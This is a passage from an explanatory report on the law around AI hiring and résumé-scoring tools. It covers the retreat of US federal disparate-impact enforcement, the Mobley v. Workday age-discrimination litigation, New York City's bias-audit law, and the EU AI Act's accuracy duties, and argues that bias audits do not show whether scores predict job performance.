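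The opinion doesn't have the force of law, and courts can still hold employers liable for adverse impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. But federal enforcement has largely stopped. The EEOC planned to close nearly all charges based only on adverse impact by September 2025. In July 2026, it listed repeal of the Guidelines among its plans, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It has since sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Repeal would remove the detailed instructions for validation but leave Title VII in place.

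The government's own hiring rules no longer refer to the Guidelines either. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the change took effect on 31 July 2026 and should have little practical effect on private employers. OPM, the federal personnel office, says agencies must still use job-related methods based on sound job analysis.

### Mobley v. Workday

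The best-known lawsuit over résumé scoring, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, has not reached the question of validity. A court order in the case describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the posting and the applicant's materials and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". This is close to a keyword match score, though the order doesn't explain how the software matches one skill to another.

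In May 2025, the court let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective claim of age discrimination. This required meeting only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In July 2026, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring adverse-impact claims under the age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

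On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the collective and to reject proposed class claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday says employers make the hiring decisions and there is no evidence its software scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weak evidence either way, because most applications to any employer fail. A useful comparison would need rejection rates for similar applicants with and without the feature. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

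The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't cover age claims, and the Uniform Guidelines never have. Under the age discrimination law, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. So even a ruling on whether the tools discriminated by age might not establish whether their scores predict performance.

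### Rules that check only for bias

A score can pass a bias check and still predict nothing. For example, if software gave every applicant a random number, all groups would pass at about the same rate. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit that compares such rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the audit doesn't have to show that the score predicts anything. Employers that break the law face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

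Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. This leaves them responsible for what their software does but doesn't require them to validate it beforehand.

The European Union's AI Act requires more than a bias audit. It classifies AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, so their developers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state how they measured it. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027.

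The Act doesn't require accuracy to mean predicting job performance, so a developer might try to meet the accuracy requirement by reporting agreement with recruiters' labels. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a plain keyword filter whose terms and weights a recruiter chose by hand would probably fall outside it.
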